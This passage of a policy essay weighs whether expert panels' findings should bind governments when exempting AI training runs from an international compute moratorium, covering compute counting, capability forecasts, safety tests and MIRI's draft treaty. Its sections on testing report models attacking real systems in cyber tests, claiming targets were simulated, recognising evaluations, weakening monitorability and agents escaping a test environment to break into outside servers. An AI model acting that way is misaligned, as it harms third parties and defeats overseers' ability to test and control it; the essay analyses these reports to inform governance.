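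Two complications affect even the case with the highest ratio. First, a panel may already have allowed for the danger. If it refuses everything with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, many of its refusals will concern activities that are almost certainly harmless. When the panel puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent, evidence that is only about twice as likely if the activity is harmless as if it is harmful would justify an override. Binding refusals would then block some reasonable exemptions, although each of those mistakes does little harm by assumption.

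The other complication is that a veto can make the panel careless. When both sides must agree, an expert who leans towards approval can recommend doubtful projects and rely on the decision-maker to stop the bad ones. Garfagnini and colleagues proved that, in their model, a decision-maker with information of its own does better by taking advice than by requiring both votes. Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually hurts the decision-maker unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In both results, a better outcome means one that better fits the decision-maker's own preferences. If governments apply the criteria honestly, advice is better because they can use their own information to correct both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. If they tend to favour their own applicants, they are most likely to misuse the power to overturn a refusal. The choice between the two systems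 therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

No panel can calculate the ratio, because it compares different kinds of loss to different people. A nursery may lose its harvest because of a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful grant harms strangers, some not yet born. For some medicines, a wrongful refusal could be the worse error. If denying a child an epilepsy drug were ten times as bad as letting a little of it leak to the black market, overriding a refusal would be justified whenever the chance of a leak was below 10 in 11. In that case, approvals should bind and refusals should be open to appeal.

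Governments would have to settle the ratio before requests arrive, or each would be tempted to choose one that suited its own applicant. They would not need to agree on an exact figure. With the panel and governments in the example, a country that put the ratio at 50 and one that put it at 500 would both want binding refusals and a veto on approvals.

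## What expert findings about an AI training run can establish

How much force a panel's findings deserve also depends on how reliable they are. Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model for medical research, under a moratorium that forbids runs above 10²⁴. Its request would raise four kinds of question:

- Countable questions: how much computation will the run use, on which chips, where, and with what declared methods?
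- Predictive questions: what will the model be able to do once the company has trained it?
- Behavioural questions: is the trained model safe?
- Evaluative questions: does the medical benefit justify the risk?

Experts can already answer most questions about countable quantities well enough to settle a dispute between governments. Their answers to other questions are much less reliable, and a treaty that gave every finding the same force would give forecasts as much weight as measurements.

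### Counting computation, chips and sites

The panel can first estimate the computation required from the company's plans. By the usual formula, a model with 83 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The panel can check this against the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training, so 2,500 of them could perform at most about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. Training runs usually reach less than half of the maximum, so the company's figure is plausible. If the company had declared only 10²⁴ FLOP for the same chips and period, the panel could ask what the rest of the capacity was for.

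The count still depends on conventions. The same chip performs about twice as many operations a second in a less precise format, and a new model may build on an older one that also took a lot of computation. Governments would have to decide beforehand which operations count. After that, two competent panels should reach nearly the same number.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international limits on AI. Under these proposals, inspectors could count the chips in a declared facility, watch them with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be enough, since inspectors could shut the facility down if doubts remained. They assessed only technical feasibility, and no international inspectorate has yet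 tried the full set of measures.

Chips outside declared facilities are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search for large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The panel could therefore be confident about the computation in a facility it had inspected, but much less confident that the applicant had no chips elsewhere.

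### Why computation is only a proxy for danger

Even with a perfect count of the FLOP used in training, the panel could not tell whether the model was dangerous. The same 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model on protein structures or on computer code. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by training it further, giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They chose a cautious figure because they think setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Lawmakers still use FLOP, largely because they can estimate it before a model exists.

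A fixed limit on computation also allows more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every *m* months, a run two years from now will perform as well as a run today that uses 2^(24/*m*) times as much computation.

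| Months for the required computation to halve | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in two years |
|---|---|
| 14 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 28 × 10²⁴ |

On the central estimate, after about 19 months the medical company could train an equally good model without an exemption. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, governments would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP within two years.

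The pace may have quickened since then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains alone had doubled in pace, the required computation would halve every four months and fall by a factor of 64 over two years, instead of 8. This is only an illustration, because METR's estimate concerns overall progress at one company and a moratorium would probably slow research.

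Lowering the limit makes hidden sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for these sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. A panel's finding that runs of a certain size are harmless would therefore need a fairly early expiry date.

### Predicting what an untrained model will do

Developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, quite well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a panel would want to know about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in banking software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of the company's analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

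The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is METR's time horizon. METR gives models software tasks that it has also paid skilled people to do. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which can take the form

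chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has an 80 per cent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 32-hour task. The curve hides a good deal of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

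*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results in November. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If that rate continued, the best models would reach roughly 270 hours a year later. But this forecast is for the best models from any developer, and the panel would need one for a particular model with a fixed amount of computation.

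The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the measurements for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty that refused exemptions above a set horizon would need a wide margin for error.

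METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that companies reported from their own work. By his account, at 80 per cent reliability the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has also begun to test judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than models had a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

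Forecasters have struggled to predict even the near future. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although the new tasks make the comparison rough.

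Longer forecasts can change more abruptly. Before METR's report on Anthropic, the most optimistic forecaster among Lifland and colleagues gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, they all expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They were right to revise their forecasts on new evidence, but a panel that did the same could refuse in November an application it would have approved in October.

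### Testing whether a trained model is safe

Once a model exists, experts can observe its behaviour, but a run of clean tests only puts an upper limit on its likely failure rate. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, experts can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Forty-three clean tests would therefore show only that the rate was below about 7 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean tests, and that result would hold in use only if the model behaved the same way there as it did in the tests.

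In a series of 43 tests in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of the tests, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

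Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. A panel therefore could not establish that a model was safe by questioning it.

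Many models can also recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in its pre-release tests, a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends. Such recognition matters if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of it inside the model and, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), found that it was connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the test results for the effect of recognition.

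Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If two well-informed organisations cannot agree on why a model passed a test, a treaty panel would have difficulty certifying that the model will keep behaving well.

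Monitoring a model in use could make up for some of the weakness of earlier tests. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

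A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model attacks a stranger's software in a test, experts can conclude that it is able to do so and sometimes will. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

Even with better forecasts, someone would still have to judge whether the benefit of granting the medical company's request was worth the danger. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models in the world, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Scher and colleagues, who quote this estimate, believe developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe before they build it. But they argue that even a 10 per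 cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and they want governments to stop such development. Someone could accept Amodei's estimate and still think his company should not be building such models.

AI specialists also have no particular knowledge of medicine, so physicians would have to estimate how many patients a new drug might help. Weighing that benefit against the panel's estimate of the risk would still be a political choice.

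### Independence and access

Much of the evidence about advanced models belongs to the companies that would apply for exemptions, and outside evaluators depend on those companies for access. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens to use them. METR's findings have often been unwelcome enough to make it doubtful that it favours these companies, but a company that can withdraw access still has some influence over which questions an evaluator can investigate.

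Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of part of Anthropic's risk analysis. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

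METR had much better access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers saw less of what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of this report, without seeing much of the strongest evidence behind it.

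Anthropic's reason is serious, and it would be stronger under a moratorium, when details of efficient training methods could help someone break the limit. A treaty panel would therefore need to read confidential evidence and keep some of it secret, as physicians in sport do with medical files. A second group of experts with the same access could check the panel's conclusions.

Employees are another source of information, but their position can be uncertain, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR to investigate. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety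 researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no further details. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

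The public evidence does not show which account is right. On either account, the employer would decide what counted as sensitive and could dismiss employees who judged it differently, which would be a problem for a panel that relied on their goodwill. A treaty could give the panel a legal right to the information and a secure way to receive it, and protect employees who answered its questions.

### The expert bodies that already exist

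Three bodies bring together AI experts for governments, and none of them assesses requests for exemptions.

| Body | Members | Task | Legal effect of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, appointed by the General Assembly | Reviews research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, and reports every year | None; its reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
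| International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from about 30 countries | Reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them | None; it does not recommend policies |
| The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers | Advises the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model | An alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to |

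The EU panel comes closest to an exemption panel because it can give an opinion on a single model. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert" under the Act. The Commission may then demand information from the developer, test the model or classify it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. It may also do nothing.

The other two bodies deal with the evidence in general. They could help governments set a moratorium's criteria or decide when to lower a FLOP limit. None of the three can enter a data centre on its own authority, so even counting an applicant's chips would require an inspectorate that does not exist yet.

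### What could bind today

If governments created such an inspectorate, they could reasonably make its measurements binding. Suppose it found that the medical company had used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP under an exemption for 5 × 10²⁴. Delegates could not improve on that figure, and a second technical team could check it against the facility's records. However, the finding would cover only the chips the inspectors knew about.

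Governments could treat bad test results as binding and good ones as advisory. They could list in advance the kinds of behaviour that would suspend an exemption, such as a model attacking computers outside the test, with the suspension taking effect once a second team confirmed the result. Good results should not oblige governments to let the company continue, because experts cannot yet tell how much of a model's good behaviour depends on its recognising the test.

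Predictions are too unstable to be binding on their own. Governments could still decide which side loses when the experts are unsure, for example by refusing any run unless the panel puts the chance of certain dangerous abilities below a stated figure. If the panel could not give that assurance, it could honestly say so, and its report would settle the outcome. Under a strict figure, many large runs would probably fail today, perhaps including the medical company's, and governments would have to accept that when they wrote the rule.

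On whether an exemption is worth its risk, the experts' view should remain advice.

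## How proposed AI agreements would divide the decision

Experts can measure a training run well, but they cannot yet show in advance that the finished model will be safe. Several groups have nevertheless drafted agreements under which an authority would approve or refuse individual runs. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Under its November 2025 draft, either the United States or China could block an exemption, but neither could grant one alone.

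### The institute's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs by size. Runs below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could complete in about a week, need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and larger ones are banned. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Many of these models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and governments can no longer stop people from using the many that developers have released publicly.

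Article III creates an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. It also creates a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate inspections, track chips and assess training runs. The Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

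Under Article IV, the technical body may grant exemptions, called "specific carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out may allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight. For a smaller run that needs approval, a carve-out may create a presumption that the technical body will agree.

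On a literal reading, a medical company that wanted to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. The Director-General would have to consider the project safe, the technical body would have to authorise it, and both Council members would have to refrain from vetoing it. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, because Article IV requires this for every run above 10²² FLOP. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes.

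The inspectors' one clearly technical task is to check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's approved list. They can also refuse on other grounds. They represent their governments, and the draft does not require them to be independent or to give reasons. The final decision on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore political, even though no council votes on it.

### Who could overturn a refusal

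The technical body's approval of a carve-out has less force than a default-binding finding, because a single government can cancel it.

A refusal is much harder to undo than a permission, because a veto can cancel a permission but cannot grant one, and only the technical body can authorise a carve-out. If the Director-General considered an American model unsafe, the United States could not overturn that judgement alone. It could do so with China, either by recalling the Director-General and appointing a more willing one or by amending the agreement. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, without a vote by the other parties.

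Nobody else has a clear way to challenge a refusal. Any party may raise a concern under Article XI, and the Council can help resolve it, but the procedure is mainly for complaints about another country's conduct. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could play that role in a dispute between Brazil and India, but hardly in one about an American or Chinese training run. Unlike an athlete, the applicant cannot appeal to a second group of experts.

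Ignoring a refusal would be dangerous because the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Other countries may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. A government that let a hospital train a forbidden model could face these responses even if the model's purpose was medical.

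In effect, the draft makes technical refusals binding on any single government and leaves approvals open to veto, although Scher and colleagues do not describe it that way. The arrangement is weaker once training has begun. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause the run until it considers it safe to continue. But a pause order is also one of the body's decisions, so read literally, the draft would let the United States veto an order to pause an American run. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this and could correct it by exempting pause orders from the veto.

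Urgent changes to the limits have a similar weakness. The Director-General may change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days without the Council's approval. Suppose a new training method makes a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁴ used to be, and the Director-General halves the limit. If either government withholds its approval, the old limit returns a month later. The text does not forbid a second urgent order, but either government could veto that too. The consensus rule makes it hard for a government to obtain an exemption against technical advice, but also for technical staff to tighten a limit that has become too lax.

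The Director-General is also not very independent. A Director-General who wants a second term needs the support of both governments, which also set and fund the technical body's budget. When a term ends, either government could refuse to agree on a successor. At the WTO, governments that lost cases could avoid binding rulings because posts were left empty. Under this draft, a vacancy would block new exemptions while the ban continued, because nobody could certify that an activity is safe.

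Outsiders would learn little about any of these decisions. Scher and colleagues do not define "safe" or require the Director-General to publish reasons for granting or refusing a carve-out. The technical body would pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so a French or Indian company would reveal its project to two foreign governments. The body could release detailed results of its tests on trained models only if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

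The draft also has a gap that could affect medical developers, who might prefer to adapt an existing model rather than train a new one. If a company wanted to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt a model, it would exceed the special limit for existing models, so the agreement would ban the run. But the paragraph on carve-outs creates a presumption of approval for runs of this size without mentioning the special limit, so it is unclear how the technical body should treat the request.

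### The earlier, more centralised draft

The institute previously proposed a stronger international agency in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft set the same FLOP limits but had more governments share the power to grant exemptions.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected governments | The United States and China at first |
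| Exemption above 10²⁴ FLOP | The Director-General considers it safe and two-thirds of the Council approve | The Director-General considers it safe, the technical body authorises it and neither member vetoes it |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency decides, and 30 days without a reply count as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
| Keeping an urgent change beyond 30 days | Majority of members voting | Consensus |
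| Recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |

If all 15 members voted, an exemption would need ten votes to pass, and six could block it. China alone could not block an exemption for an American medical model, and China and the United States would need at least eight more votes to exempt each other's companies.

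The Director-General's refusal would formally bind the Council, because governments could vote only on activities that the Director-General considered safe. But the ten votes needed for an exemption would also be enough to dismiss the Director-General. A determined majority could therefore eventually obtain the exemption, but it would first have to remove the Director-General, which would be hard to do without attracting attention.

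The agency could extend the 30-day deadline any number of times by giving notice, though parties could appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay. The later draft has no deadline, so an inspector's failure to reply has the same effect as a refusal.

Scher and colleagues justify the smaller Council by citing the two countries' lead in AI and arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent. The smaller Council probably also improved the agreement's chances of adoption, since the agreement would achieve little if either country refused to join. The earlier draft was fairer to other countries. Under that draft, Brazil might have had a seat on the council judging a Brazilian applicant's request, and no single hostile government could have blocked the request.

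### Higher limits and weaker bodies

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require an authority's approval before some training runs can start. The proposals differ widely in the size of run they would ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, with a licensing system for runs above 10²⁵.

A medical model that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal without an exemption under the institute's draft, but its size alone would not require even a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal. Governments therefore decide many future exemption requests when they choose the limit. A high limit spares them arguments about individual projects but lets developers train fairly large models without anyone examining them first. A low limit gives much more power to whoever grants exemptions, who must separate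 harmless models from dangerous ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the institute's treaty proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that this distinction is hard to draw.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a far weaker body. Its publicly named members would come from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, an industry that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. They would read AI companies' answers about who holds control and state whether those answers hold up. They would not test models or certify them as safe. Their only power would be "to make going ahead without an answer visible". The body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

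Such a body could not run an exemption system, but the idea behind it also supports advisory findings. A company or government may hesitate to proceed if everyone can see it has ignored an expert's question. This pressure works only if investors, voters or other governments care enough to penalize it, and a company that expects to earn billions from a model may accept some embarrassment.

### Finke's plan for relaxing the limits

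Governments would also have to decide when to raise a FLOP limit for everyone. Finke (2026) considers this decision in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assuming that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute. The paper does not cover exemptions for individual projects, but both decisions require someone to judge whether more training has become safe enough.

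Governments could appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the cap only when it approves. The council might, for example, estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits. Finke expects governments to disagree with its conclusions. One government might worry more about mass unemployment and less about AI escaping human control, or governments as a group might be more or less cautious than the experts. They would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and would be less likely to join. Finke also assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that felt trapped by the experts might break the agreement.

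The experts could answer narrower questions instead, such as whether an AI system resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes work by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system. They often succeeded in individual cases, but nobody succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The system would have passed a treaty test that required it to survive 3,000 hours without anyone succeeding in every case. A precise criterion makes the experts' answer easier to check, but it may not measure the danger that governments care about. Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet any condition a treaty sets, whatever its purpose.

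Finke ultimately recommends a five-year limit on AI training. During that time, a new organisation, which need not consist of scientists, would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. They would need the countries' approval, because Finke fears that an organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax. The organisation would then determine whether the conditions had been met. Finke does not specify whether governments could reject that finding.

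The same division would suit exemptions. A panel could propose criteria, governments could adopt or reject them, and the panel could apply them to each request. Governments would give up some control over individual requests, but only after approving the criteria. Under the plan, if the countries cannot agree on conditions after five years, they must either extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This is a weakness, because a government that wanted to end the limits could reject every proposal and refuse an extension. The danger is smaller for exemptions, because the ban would stay in place if governments failed to agree on criteria.

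### An invented request under four rules

In a hypothetical request, a company wants to train an antibiotic-design model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of data. By the usual formula, this takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the legal limit. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need about 87 days. The treaty allows an exemption if the model is likely to be useful and its risk is "acceptable". A council of 15 governments votes on requests by simple majority unless the rule provides otherwise.

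The expert panel confirms the size of the run. It finds that the model would probably speed up the search for new antibiotics, and that a model within the limit would be much less useful. But the panel cannot show that the model would be safe. It estimates a 0.5 to 8 per cent chance that the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and existing tests cannot narrow that range. The panel recommends refusal, but eight of the 15 governments want to grant the exemption.

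Suppose that a year later, better tests lower the estimate to less than 0.5 per cent and the panel recommends approval. By then most governments have turned against the project because they fear criminals will steal the model. The four rules produce different results at the two stages.

| Rule | The panel recommends refusal, but eight governments want to grant | The panel recommends approval, but most governments object |
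|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Granted | Refused |
| Determinative on facts | Granted if the eight governments accept the panel's estimate of the risk | Refused if the governments rely on grounds other than the estimate |
| Refusals bind and governments may veto approvals | Refused | Refused |
| Fully binding | Refused | Granted |

If the panel's findings are advisory, the council decides, and eight governments can grant the exemption over the panel's objection. The panel should publish its report before the vote, because otherwise outsiders could not tell that the council had overridden it. The company will lobby governments, which may support an antibiotic model this year in return for votes on a weather model next year.

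The rule is likely to fail gradually, because each exemption may look reasonable by itself. If governments granted ten exemptions, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

Even so, an advisory rule has considerable advantages for AI. A range of 0.5 to 8 per cent leaves a lot of room for judgement, and governments may have information that the panel lacks, such as reports of a resistant infection spreading in several countries. The panel can also be frank about its uncertainty, because an inconclusive report does not automatically block the project.

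**Determinative findings.** The council still decides, but no government may claim that the risk is below 0.5 per cent or that the panel has misunderstood the biology. The eight governments must argue that new antibiotics are worth a risk of up to 8 per cent. They can argue this only because the treaty requires the risk to be "acceptable". If it had required the panel to show that the risk was below 1 per cent, the panel's uncertainty would have settled the matter. The wording of the criterion can therefore matter more than whether the findings are determinative.

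Under this rule, the panel's findings and the council's reasons must both be public, and a court or second panel must be able to compare them. Otherwise, governments could evade the findings as easily as they can under the 1971 drug treaty. The company's lawyers will try to have awkward questions, such as whether thieves could steal the finished model, classified as policy. The company will also press the panel to lower the top of its range.

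This arrangement is attractive because ministers would have to take responsibility in public. Those who voted for the exemption would have to defend an 8 per cent risk and could not reassure people that the model was harmless. Some might decide that they could not defend that risk.

A binding refusal by the panel ends the matter for now. The company can reapply with new evidence, remove data about viruses from its training material, or settle for a smaller model. The panel should publish its reasons and describe the evidence that would change its mind, leaving out details that could help someone make a weapon. Lobbyists then focus on the panel's membership and criteria. Once the panel approves a project, they turn back to governments, one of which may oppose the project mainly to hold back a foreign competitor.

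Under this rule, the panel may refuse every request if nobody can show that any large model is safe, and countries with large medical industries may then lose interest in the treaty. Safety research would suffer most, because researchers may need to train a more capable model to learn how to test one. Refusing their requests would delay evidence that could narrow the panel's range.

The best defence of this rule is that a wrongful approval is harder to correct than a wrongful refusal. A company that the panel wrongly refused can apply again next year, but a dangerous model that someone has stolen or published stays in circulation whatever governments decide afterwards. If a wrongful approval would do far more harm than a wrongful refusal, governments should rarely overturn the panel. The rule also helps a government resist pressure from its own companies, since it can truthfully say that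 it does not control the decision.

If the panel's findings are fully binding, the result is the same at first, because the panel refuses. A year later the panel approves the model, and the governments that fear theft can only ask a second panel to review the decision. If intelligence agencies have learned that criminals plan a break-in, governments must either share that secret with the panel or let the training go ahead.

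Since no politician is accountable for the outcome, the panel should publish its reasons, its votes and its members' financial interests. It would still have to withhold part of its reasoning from the public to protect commercial and security secrets. If the panel had seven members and decided by majority vote, a company would need to persuade only four of them, and no political body could stop a mistaken approval.

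Binding findings look most attractive when the governments in charge are rivals. Under the institute's November 2025 draft, a company from a small country needs the consent of both the United States and China, and each may suspect that the other's medical model has a military purpose. A panel that applies the same test to everyone might be the only way to get such a project judged on its merits.

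### The case for leaving governments the last word

Governments would have to enforce any refusal. Under the institute's draft, that could mean imposing sanctions on an ally or, in an extreme case, attacking a data centre. Scientists would not bear the consequences of such a conflict, and a government is unlikely to risk one over a judgement it does not share. *The Closing Window* (2026), which takes the institute's draft as its model, describes the goal as preserving governments' ability to restrict AI if they come to believe the risks are unacceptable. On that view, governments have to reach their own judgement about the risks, informed by experts.

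Critics of powerful technical bodies can also argue that these bodies may be overzealous. Scher and colleagues themselves argue for careful review of major changes partly because overzealous people could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit to the public. Officials whose job is to prevent a catastrophe have a reason to refuse too often, because they may get no credit if a model they approve leads to a new antibiotic but would be blamed if it helped cause an epidemic.

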